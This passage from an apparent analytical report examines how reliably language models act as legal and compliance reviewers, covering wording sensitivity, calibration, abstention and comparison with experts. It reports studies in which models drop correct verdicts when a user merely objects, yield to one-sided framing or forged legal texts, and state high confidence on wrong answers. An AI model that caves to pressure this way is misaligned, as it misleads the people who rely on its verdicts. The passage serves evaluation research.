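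The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested how sensitive models are to wording by generating 2,000 rewordings of each of five interpretation questions. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, report that he found considerable sensitivity across several models and training methods. In their own study, they asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes, wording the question about each dispute in nine ways. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent model would reach the same result all nine times.

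| Form of the question | Answers that differ from the model's majority answer (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
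| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Across all the forms, 32% of answers differed from the majority. Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same result every time. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, differed from its own majority answer 18% of the time and was fully consistent on five of the 138 disputes.

These figures overstate the problem for current models. Most of the 15 models were small, some had no training in following instructions, and the researchers read the verdict from the first word, so the models couldn't reason before answering. Double negatives confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome forms, the models were consistent on only 33% of the combinations.

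Some of the inconsistency came from models that hardly used the facts. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, the same split that results from answering "yes" or "A" to every question. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, so a test that only repeated that question would have made them seem perfectly reliable.

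Irrelevant changes to a prompt still affect current models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some answers about non-disclosure agreements change when the prompt also contains other questions. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a researcher describes how an irrelevant remark about the colour red influenced a model's answer to a question about tomatoes. Instructions also affect answers. Marino and colleagues made GPT-4o's grades stricter by asking it to be harsh.

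It is hard to reword a legal question without changing its meaning, because the verdict can depend on one word. "Notify each subscriber" and "inform subscribers" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but only the first clearly requires a message to every customer. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of language models used as graders, avoids paraphrases partly for this reason. Its researchers repeated the request, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. For nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these changes flipped 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. The tasks were hard cases of harmful content, AI-written text and political bias, so the rates for compliance work could differ.

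A model should also change its verdict when the rule changes. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) describes a test that keeps the document the same but deletes the rule, replaces it with one from another field, or reverses its obligations. If the verdict stays the same, the model may be relying on what compliant documents usually look like, or on what it learned in training. An ordinary accuracy score can't show this, because a model can reach the right verdict without using the rule.

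### When the user objects

Providers often dispute unfavourable verdicts. A good reviewer reconsiders if the provider points out a missed paragraph, but not if the provider merely insists. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built on Korean court decisions, similarly counts a reversal as a fault if the model gives up a correct answer without being given any new legal argument or evidence.

Virgolin and colleagues' 2026 challenge on the EU AI Act compared five specialist assistants with three general systems as baselines. In the easy mode, each system just answered the question. In the hard mode, the question came after a nine-turn conversation. The user then objected that the answer might contain made-up content and asked the system to think again, and only the final answer counted.

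| System | Fully correct, easy mode | Fully correct, hard mode | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialist) | 90.3% | 87.0% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act (baseline) | 89.4% | 89.1% | −0.3 |
| Pharos Labs (specialist) | 89.1% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1% | 84.8% | −4.3 |
| Antifragile AI (specialist) | 81.2% | 80.0% | −1.2 |
| Anonymous 1 (specialist) | 80.6% | 85.2% | +4.6 |
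| Unnamed model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | +5.8 |
| Anonymous 2 (specialist) | 62.7% | 61.8% | −0.9 |

Each of the 110 questions is worth 0.9 points, so the largest fall, for GPT-5.5 with web search, is about five questions. Two of the weaker systems improved. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the objection prompted a better answer when the first was poor.

This is encouraging, but the scores show only the net change. A system that corrected ten wrong answers and changed ten right answers to wrong ones would appear stable. The hard mode also combines a long conversation with an objection, so their effects could offset each other. The objection was also mild, because the user didn't argue for any particular answer.

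Only two specialists, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all the baselines overall, and each did so in both modes. The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, but only two measure whether the answer is correct. The others cover citations, brevity, tone and speed. Pharos Labs leads largely because its answers are short and have few unnecessary citations. On fully correct answers, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts was level with both specialists in the easy mode and two to three points ahead in the hard mode. On this evidence, a company that wants correct verdicts would have little reason to prefer the specialists.

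Suttle and Lillis tried a stronger objection on their split decisions. After a model decided a case, the user presented an argument for the other side, written by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 changed its own decision 6% to 11% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10% to 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% to 66% of the time, and one small model 92%.

A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake here, since judges had disagreed about every one of these cases. But Suttle and Lillis also gave the models the same arguments in a fresh request that didn't mention the earlier decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reached a different decision only 11% to 18% of the time. The arguments were equally strong both times, so most of Claude's reversals must come from the conversation itself, perhaps from a tendency to agree with the user. An office that wants a model to reconsider a verdict could therefore submit the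 objection with the file as a new request.

Models that grade non-legal material reverse their verdicts even more often when the objections continue. In *Jagged Judges*, a single scripted objection changed about 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 32% of GPT-5's. Over longer exchanges of scripted objections, the nine models reversed 25% to 71% of their verdicts. Stability under repetition did not reliably predict stability under objections. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest flip rate under trivial changes, 2%, but reversed 44% of its verdicts under sustained objections.

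The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the rates for most kinds of objection were 5 to 13 points lower. The researchers did not give people the same test, so nobody knows whether human graders would have kept their verdicts longer.

Between 56% and 63% of the reversals under scripted objections changed a right verdict to a wrong one. These figures are consistent with the models reversing right verdicts at about the same rate as wrong ones. If a grader is right on 60% of difficult items and reverses its yes-or-no verdicts at random, 60% of the reversals will be from right to wrong.

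In compliance work, the reversals would mostly turn failing verdicts into passes, because a provider has reason to dispute a failing verdict but not a mistaken pass. This would happen even if the model were equally likely to reverse either verdict when challenged. The model would therefore miss more violations and raise fewer false alarms.

### When only the framing changes

A provider decides how to present its system to the reviewer. Two files can contain the same facts about SafeRoute, with one opening on the company's safety record and the other on the gap in suburban data. Marino and colleagues warn that providers may also write with an automated reader in mind.

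The best legal evidence on this comes from the main experiment by Suttle and Lillis. Four models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides of the 15 cases. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, always by different authors. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each author would win half the time. The researchers therefore measure persuadability as the distance from an even split:

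$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins for two authors who met $n$ times. In the most uneven pairings, the stronger author won 66% to 79% of the time when the large proprietary models judged, and up to 91% when one open model did. The facts of each case stayed the same, and each author argued each side equally often.

Judges should respond to good arguments, so this figure combines a legitimate effect with a worrying one. To separate them, Suttle and Lillis had authors compete against themselves, with one version given a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore accounts for part of the advantage, but it is unclear how much of the rest comes from style.

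The order of the arguments should not affect the outcome, but reversing it changed 11% to 18% of outcomes for the large proprietary models. It changed 58% for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, more than the 50% expected if each decision were random. Some of these changes would have happened if the same prompt had simply been repeated. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning, repetition alone would change between 8% and 15% of outcomes, so the 11% that changed after the reversal may not be due to order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same setting, repetition accounts for at most 6%, compared with 18% after the reversal.

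Unlike the arguments in a trial, a compliance file is written by only one side. In the most similar test, a model received a single argument against its original decision, in a fresh request. The large proprietary models changed their decision 7% to 19% of the time, which for some of them is within the range seen when the same request is repeated. DeepSeek's two models changed theirs about three-quarters of the time, and Qwen3-32B up to 93%. An office that chooses an open model, perhaps to keep confidential files on its own computers, could therefore end up with one that accepts nearly any one-sided account.

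Framing also includes the authorities a document cites. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered from memory, with the two relevant acts, or with versions of them altered to point towards a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

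| Model | From memory | With the correct texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Most of the models scored lower with the altered texts, so they were following the alterations. Gemini must also have changed many answers that it had got right from memory.

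Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer too readily to apparent authority, and that larger models do so more. The results could also be interpreted more charitably, because the alterations changed dates, scope and the relations between provisions, and so changed the meaning of the law the models were given. A lawyer who received a forged regulation might well apply it too. Llama may have resisted the altered texts better only because it attends less closely to the text it is given, since it also gained the least from the correct texts. The problem also occurs in medicine, where Gemini scored just 18.8% on questions with altered reference texts.

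The experiment therefore tests trust in a source more than framing. Including the text of the law makes a model's verdicts more accurate only if the text is genuine and in force. An office should take the text from an official source, never from the provider's file, because the model doesn't reliably detect a false or outdated version.

There is less evidence on tone. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), a study of compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, compared a model grader with human experts. The grader consistently overrated plausible-sounding justifications from a Llama model. For explanations from BERT, agreement was 50% among the human experts and 11.1% for the grader. But the two sets of explanations differed in substance as well as style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sounding plausible.

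Researchers have run far larger controlled tests on general graders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) analyses 100,668 prompts made by adding cues, such as a change of sentiment, to 972 items. With other factors held equal, the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for initially correct verdicts as for initially incorrect ones. Like Jev, the systems in that study choose from fixed options.

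No published experiment seems to add claims of compliance, a confident tone or extra length to real or realistic compliance files while keeping the facts fixed. AIReg-Bench can't serve as this test, because its excerpts were written without the claims of compliance that a real provider might make. A suitable test would use several versions of each file with the same facts, and compare how often the verdict changes between versions with how often it changes when the same version is repeated. Experts would have to judge the versions too, since a confident tone may also sway people.

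### One answer to a disputed question

In every test so far, a change of verdict counts as a defect. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a stable verdict can also be a problem, because of what they call ambiguity collapse. Some legal terms have several legitimate interpretations, and a model that picks one without mentioning the others hides the choice from the person who relies on its verdict.

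Their argument covers both words with several distinct meanings and words with one meaning but unclear limits. "Sufficiently representative" has both problems. It could mean representative of the city's roads or of its accidents, and under either reading nobody has said how close the match must be. A model that answers only "compliant" has chosen a meaning and a threshold without stating either. The provider then sees the verdict as a finding about its data, although part of it is a decision about what the law means.

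Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", because state law had banned such books from school libraries. The Bible is a borderline case, since it certainly refers to such acts. A "yes" or "no" from the model would not show that the case is borderline, but a short explanation of why it is would let the district make the decision and defend it.

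A model can answer a legal question consistently even when judges disagree about it. Judges had disagreed on all 500 questions used by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 on 89.4% of them. Rerunning a question on Claude 3.5 would therefore usually not have revealed that it was open to dispute.

Comparing different models helps more than repeating the question to one model, but it can mislead in the same way. In *Jagged Judges*, agreement among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would survive an objection. An office could therefore send a file to a lawyer whenever several models disagree. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time on the split decisions, and with the court only 53% to 54% of the time. Two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one would disagree two-thirds of the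 time. The models may have agreed because they learned from similar texts, or because the summaries favoured one side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think such agreement may be worse than open disagreement, because it looks like a consensus.

People also reach different verdicts on legal questions. Two lawyers may give a client opposite advice, and the experts on AIReg-Bench typically differed by more than a grade on the same excerpt. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers tried to predict a hidden term in three contract disputes and were right nearly 60% of the time. The best models answered every question correctly on one of the three, about a contingency fee, but three disputes are too few to rank models against lawyers.

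Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people also settle on one reading of an ambiguous text, but see three differences. A model is cheap and always available, so one interpretation can spread to very many cases. People tend to treat a model's answer as final, whereas they might discuss a colleague's opinion. And a court or regulator that settles a meaning gives reasons under its own name, and the losing side can appeal.

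The second difference is a claim about users, and the paper offers less evidence for it than for the others. The third depends on the office, which could also attach reasons and a right of appeal to a model's verdict. The first is harder to remedy. When six lawyers differ, a provider's result depends partly on which lawyer it gets, but their disagreement shows that the standard is unsettled. Using one model for every file makes treatment more uniform, but it also hides the possibility of another reading.

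Human and model verdicts also vary for different reasons. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 judges and 91 law students from earlier experiments. It attributes the differences between people to factors such as life experience, and the differences between runs of the model to chance alone. A party can ask a judge to explain a departure from an earlier ruling and challenge the explanation. If a model's verdict changed because of a rounding difference on a server, the change has no legal reason behind it that a party could challenge, whatever explanation the model writes.

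Models also disagree with people about the meaning of ordinary language, and a low flip rate wouldn't reveal this. The insurance disputes in *Prompting from the bench* came with answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the damage was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. Even with the question form and cut-off that suited it best, GPT-4 matched the majority of people in 83% of the disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

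None of these studies gives the same lawyer the same file twice, so they can't show whether a model asked the same question again changes its verdict more or less often than a lawyer would. They mostly compare different people, which is more like comparing different models than rerunning one.

Scoring methods can encourage ambiguity collapse. The marking scheme in the AI Act challenge counted "not necessarily" as a wrong answer to a question about tools that remove duplicate records, and the eight systems failed that question in 45 of 48 gradings. A developer who tuned an assistant to this scheme would teach it to answer "no" and leave out the exception for systems that profile people.

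## Overconfidence and declining to answer

A model can give the same answer every time to a question on which judges disagree, so an office can't rely on inconsistent answers to warn it that a verdict may be wrong. The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. If its stated confidence matches how often it is right, a lawyer could accept the high-confidence verdicts and reread the rest.

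### What calibration measures

A reviewer is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. To check this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

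$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Average stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 points | 0.020 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.125. It measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. This model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. It is overconfident overall, with an average confidence of 83.5% and an accuracy of 75%. The last bin is the most dangerous, because a lawyer is least likely to recheck its 50 verdicts, ten of which are wrong.

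Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which verdicts to reread. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has an ECE of zero, but the figure is the same for right and wrong verdicts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. This reviewer would score 0.188, while an equally accurate reviewer who stated 95% on right verdicts and 55% on wrong ones would score 0.078.

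Small samples also inflate the ECE. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *TypedBench* that even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of up to 0.049 on some of their questions, which had 500 items each.

### Confident errors on legal questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 language models on reasoning tasks and found that they were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

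The differences between models are large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as spatial reasoning, arithmetic and the exact wording of famous books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would have scored 0.188. Flash-Lite did well at finding unfair clauses in Badhe and Tiwari's test, so high recall does not guarantee that a model's confidence is usable.

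No published study seems to measure the expected calibration error of models' verdicts on real contracts, privacy policies or technical documentation. The nearest evidence on stated confidence comes from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), which tested three chatbots on 60 short scenarios in Indian contract law. For each scenario, the chatbots had to give a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%.

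Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, but it was right on half of the ten scenarios that dealt mostly with a 2018 change in the law. John and colleagues suspect that the many court decisions from before the change outweigh the new rule in what the models learned, but they couldn't test this from outside the systems. Confidence may also have been higher because the researchers told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict. One scenario type involved a question that Indian courts hadn't settled, and the best response would have been to say so.

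An office could instead ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence, though unanimous answers are sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models the same questions about 93 non-disclosure agreements. When all twelve of a model's answers to a question agreed, they were right 80% of the time for Jev, 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 89% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. Thirteen of Jev's 17 unanimous errors concerned statements that the contract did not address.

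In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) looked for a sign of confident errors inside three small open models by slightly disturbing the input and measuring how far each model's internal state moved. The state moved about as much on questions that a different model had confidently answered wrong as on questions that the different model had confidently answered right, so a confident error can be as stable as a correct answer.

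### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains, this makes guessing the best strategy, since any chance of being right beats leaving the question blank. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points and declining costs nothing. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - c(1-p)$ points, so it should answer only if

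$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a model earns one point for a correct answer and none for declining, it should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, but when each wrong answer loses four points, it should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

Developers tune models on tests of the first kind, which may be why the models guess so readily. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

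A reviewer may decline to answer for two reasons. The document may not contain the answer, as when a privacy policy gives no retention period, or the reviewer may be unable to decide, for example, whether "as long as necessary" is specific enough. Saying that the policy gives no period is still a verdict and can be wrong, whereas a reviewer who can't tell leaves the question to someone else.

### When the right answer isn't among the options

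The most detailed legal test of abstention measures whether models decline to choose when the correct answer is missing. American judges often follow a citation with a brief statement of what the cited case decided, called its holding. Each question in CaseHOLD, a 2021 dataset, consists of a passage with the holding removed and five candidates to fill the gap. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 test items. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

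With "none" as an option, a model can err by picking a holding when none is right or by abstaining when the right one is listed. The second column below shows results from the original five-option test, and the last two show results from the version with "none".

| Model | Accuracy, original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
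| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |

The first six are generative models, which write text. They picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. In one item, the passage concerned a court's refusal to introduce a remedy that only looked better in hindsight. All six chose the planted holding, which shared words with the passage but addressed a different point of law, a remedy that someone had failed to pursue in time.

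In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence, which gave little warning of wrong answers. When an item had no correct holding, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. Rejecting every answer with a confidence below 0.90 removed many wrong picks, but an office would need labelled examples to choose that cut-off.

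These results may not carry over to the strongest models. Most of the six are small and cheap, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. Gemini identified the right holding from the citation alone in 74% of a sample of the original items, but replacing every case name and citation with a fictitious one lowered accuracy by at most 5.7 points across the ten models.

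The task is also citation, which differs from judging compliance. *LegalHalluLens*, which uses the CUAD contracts, is a closer comparison. GPT-5.2 reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where the contract had none, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 19.1%. These rates are much lower than those for the case-law items, probably because contracts seldom contain a decoy chosen because it resembles the right answer. Some compliance files do contain near misses, though. For example, a shop's policy might say how long customers have to return goods, and a model looking for the data retention period might report that period instead.

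### Decision models

A decision model receives a text, a question and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. The first was Jev, the cheap system in the contract test by Zhang and colleagues. TypeSafe released it in September 2026 after training it to give probabilities that match outcomes. Others soon followed, and they cost very little to run. On the original CaseHOLD test, Perplexity's pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1/55 of the cost.

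Unlike most generative models, Jev errs toward abstaining. It picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items that had no right one, but it abstained on 26% of the items that did. Demir's conclusion that generative and decision models fail in opposite directions fits Jev well but not the other three decision models. In particular, pplx-decider abstained on answerable items less often than any generative model and picked a wrong holding more often than Gemini.

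The clearer advantage of a decision model is that the user can choose how cautious it should be, for instance by rejecting every answer for which "none" has a probability above 20%. This works only if "none" usually has a higher probability when the right holding is missing. When a random item without a right holding was compared with a random item with one, the first had the higher probability of "none" 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Even so, no threshold on any decision model matched Gemini's balance between detecting missing holdings and abstaining needlessly. At Gemini's rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider detected 57.7% of the cases where the right holding was missing, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

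A firm that can't send client files to an outside service could train its own model. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 items, without showing it the right answers. Its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, which made its errors more predictable, but it still picked a holding in 31% of the items that had no right one.

Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Sharma and colleagues tested Jev on invented documents, using tasks where a stated rule determines the right answer. When Jev ranked customer complaints by urgency, its accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% depending on how the same rule was worded. If its confidence doesn't fall as much as its accuracy, a confidence threshold tuned on one wording will let through more errors on another.

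Missing information was a bigger problem. When the researchers deleted a fact needed to apply the ranking rule, two answers became equally likely, but Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89. In another task, they removed the right option and offered "none of the above", which Jev chose for only 56% of the 54 items. Jev was underconfident on most questions with complete information but overconfident on one about harmful requests, so an office can't correct its probabilities with a single adjustment.

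The same benchmark has a compliance task in which a model checks a customer's request against four company rules. The rules are short and exact, which makes this one of the easier kinds of compliance work. Jev judged all 300 requests correctly and nearly always named the right rule, but it gave the lowest possible severity rating to a third of the violations it identified.

### Weighing the two errors

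Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters in which someone submitted false AI output. In 933 of them, a cited authority was real but didn't support the point it was cited for. When a model declines to answer needlessly, the only harm is usually the time a lawyer spends looking something up.

One way to reduce wrong citations is to accept an answer only if a second model gives the same one and send the rest to a person. On 3,720 items, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4% and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person even though the right holding was there. Accepting only the answers that pplx-decider also gave cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised needless referrals to 12.7%.

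Suppose a wrong citation costs as much as $k$ needless reviews. For every 100 items, the total cost, measured in reviews, is:

| | Formula | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | $18.4k + 3.0$ | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Both models must agree | $9.4k + 12.7$ | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

The second policy avoids 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless reviews, so it is better once $k$ exceeds 9.7/9.0, or about 1.08. Nobody has measured $k$ for legal research. If a needless review costs €50 in lawyer's time and a wrong citation costs €2,000 to fix, $k$ is 40. At such values, an office should use a much more cautious policy than either of these. Even at $k=10$, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half the items to a person and left wrong citations in about 2% or fewer.

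For compliance, $k$ would be how many times worse a missed violation is than a needless second reading. The break-even point would also change, because it depends on how often the right answer is missing, which was 31% of the time in this test. If a right holding were always present, the agreement rule would add about 14 needless reviews per 100 items and prevent at most about ten wrong citations, the number Gemini alone would give, so the break-even $k$ would be at least 1.4.

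The table also understates how much a person has to read, because it leaves out reviews of items that really had no right holding. Someone still has to look for the correct authority for those items. If we count every item that doesn't end in a citation, a person has to review about 22% of items with Gemini alone and between 35% and 44% with the agreement rule.

An office could apply the cost ratio directly to a decision model's probabilities, but calibration errors can then lead to bad decisions. Sharma and colleagues tried this on 500 emails, about half of them fraudulent, with a missed fraud costing as much as 20 false alarms. If a model is well calibrated, flagging every email with a fraud probability above 1/21, or 4.8%, minimizes the expected cost. Jev's most likely answer was right about 98% of the time, but it was so underconfident about legitimate emails that the rule flagged 498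 of the 500.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

In practice, a model's stated confidence is useful to the extent that it saves people reading. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 750 medical audits, which resemble compliance checks. A model searches a patient's record, applies a clinical standard, gives a verdict and states its confidence. A typical question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Cases below a confidence threshold go to a clinician, whom the researchers assume to be right 90% of the time.

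GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76% with a margin for chance, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician, and Sonnet 29.6%. If the cases had been chosen at random, both models would have had to send roughly 48%. Using Sonnet's confidence to choose the cases therefore saved the clinician about twice as much reading as using GPT-5.4's, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

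The clinician is assumed to make mistakes too, so no threshold could have raised reliability above 90%. Nobody carried out the reviews, so actual reliability could be lower, particularly if reviewers tend to accept the model's verdict. Some models also use few distinct confidence values, which limits the choice of thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five in all 750 cases.

An office has to set its threshold using files that experts have already judged. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that calculates the error rate among the verdicts each possible threshold would accept, then adds a margin for chance. The office uses the most permissive threshold that keeps this total below its error limit. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong, it would need at least 59 accepted verdicts without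 an error, or 93 with one error. It would need more if it tried many thresholds on the same files. The guarantee covers only files similar to those in the sample, so a threshold set on large companies' privacy policies might fail on those of small shops.

The model can also decide for itself when to decline. Okutomi gave GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model, 532 yes-or-no questions on general facts. When it had to answer, it was wrong with at least 80% confidence on 21.1% of them. When it could decline questions that were too vague, such errors fell to 2.8% of all questions, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions, and a quarter of those answers were still wrong. Assuming it would have answered the other questions the same way in both cases, it would have been right on about 56% of the questions it declined, little better than chance.

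A separate check can catch some of the files that should not be judged as they stand. *Solving versus Verifying* tests this on tax questions with contradictory facts. It uses one request to get the answer and another to check only whether the facts conflict, and a reported conflict overrides the answer. With this method, models abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory questions, and accuracy on the sound ones fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Long documents would be harder, since most of the contradictions that models reported in privacy policies were false alarms, and each false alarm would send a sound file to a person.

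## Testing whether a model can replace an expert reviewer

Sending doubtful files to an expert helps only if the expert judges them better than the model does, which is hard to establish when experts disagree. On AIReg-Bench, experts sometimes gave the same excerpt very different grades, so a model could match one expert exactly and still be far from the others. A model's score against the experts' median doesn't show whether an expert would do better, because a single expert wouldn't match that median perfectly either. A fair comparison has to score the model and an expert against the same standard.

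### Leaving out one expert at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a comparison. They recommend at least three experts and between 50 and 100 files. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert, $j$.
2. For each file, measure how close the model's grade is to the remaining experts' grades, and how close expert $j$'s grade is to them.
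3. Calculate $a_j$, the share of files on which the model is at least as close as expert $j$, and $h_j$, the share on which expert $j$ is at least as close as the model. A tie counts towards both.
4. Check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$:

$$a_j > h_j - \varepsilon$$

5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the experts.

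The three experts who read the SafeRoute excerpt graded it 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it 3. If we leave out the expert who chose 2, Gemini is closer than that expert to the remaining grades, which are both 3. If we leave out an expert who chose 3, Gemini ties with that expert because they gave the same grade.

The test is also fairer than scoring against a single label when experts disagree about a file. For example, a model that gives the credit-scoring excerpt a 1 ties with all three experts, who graded it 1, 5 and 5.

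The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, since experts cost more. It can decide the result. Suppose that on 60 files the model is closer ten times, the expert is closer 12 times, and they tie 38 times. Then $a_j$ is 80% and $h_j$ is 83%. With no allowance the model fails. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is

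$$t = \frac{(h_j - a_j) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.033 - 0.2}{0.61/\sqrt{60}} \approx -2.1$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the file-by-file differences. The probability of a value this low by chance is about 2%, so the model succeeds, and it would still succeed after the correction if the results for the other two experts were the same. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than every expert.

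That may be acceptable to a researcher who needs labels for thousands of sentences. In compliance work, saving a lawyer's fee doesn't make a missed violation less serious. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that the user can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be. When the stakes are high, they suggest requiring the model to succeed against more than half of the experts.

### Three of ten models pass on AIReg-Bench

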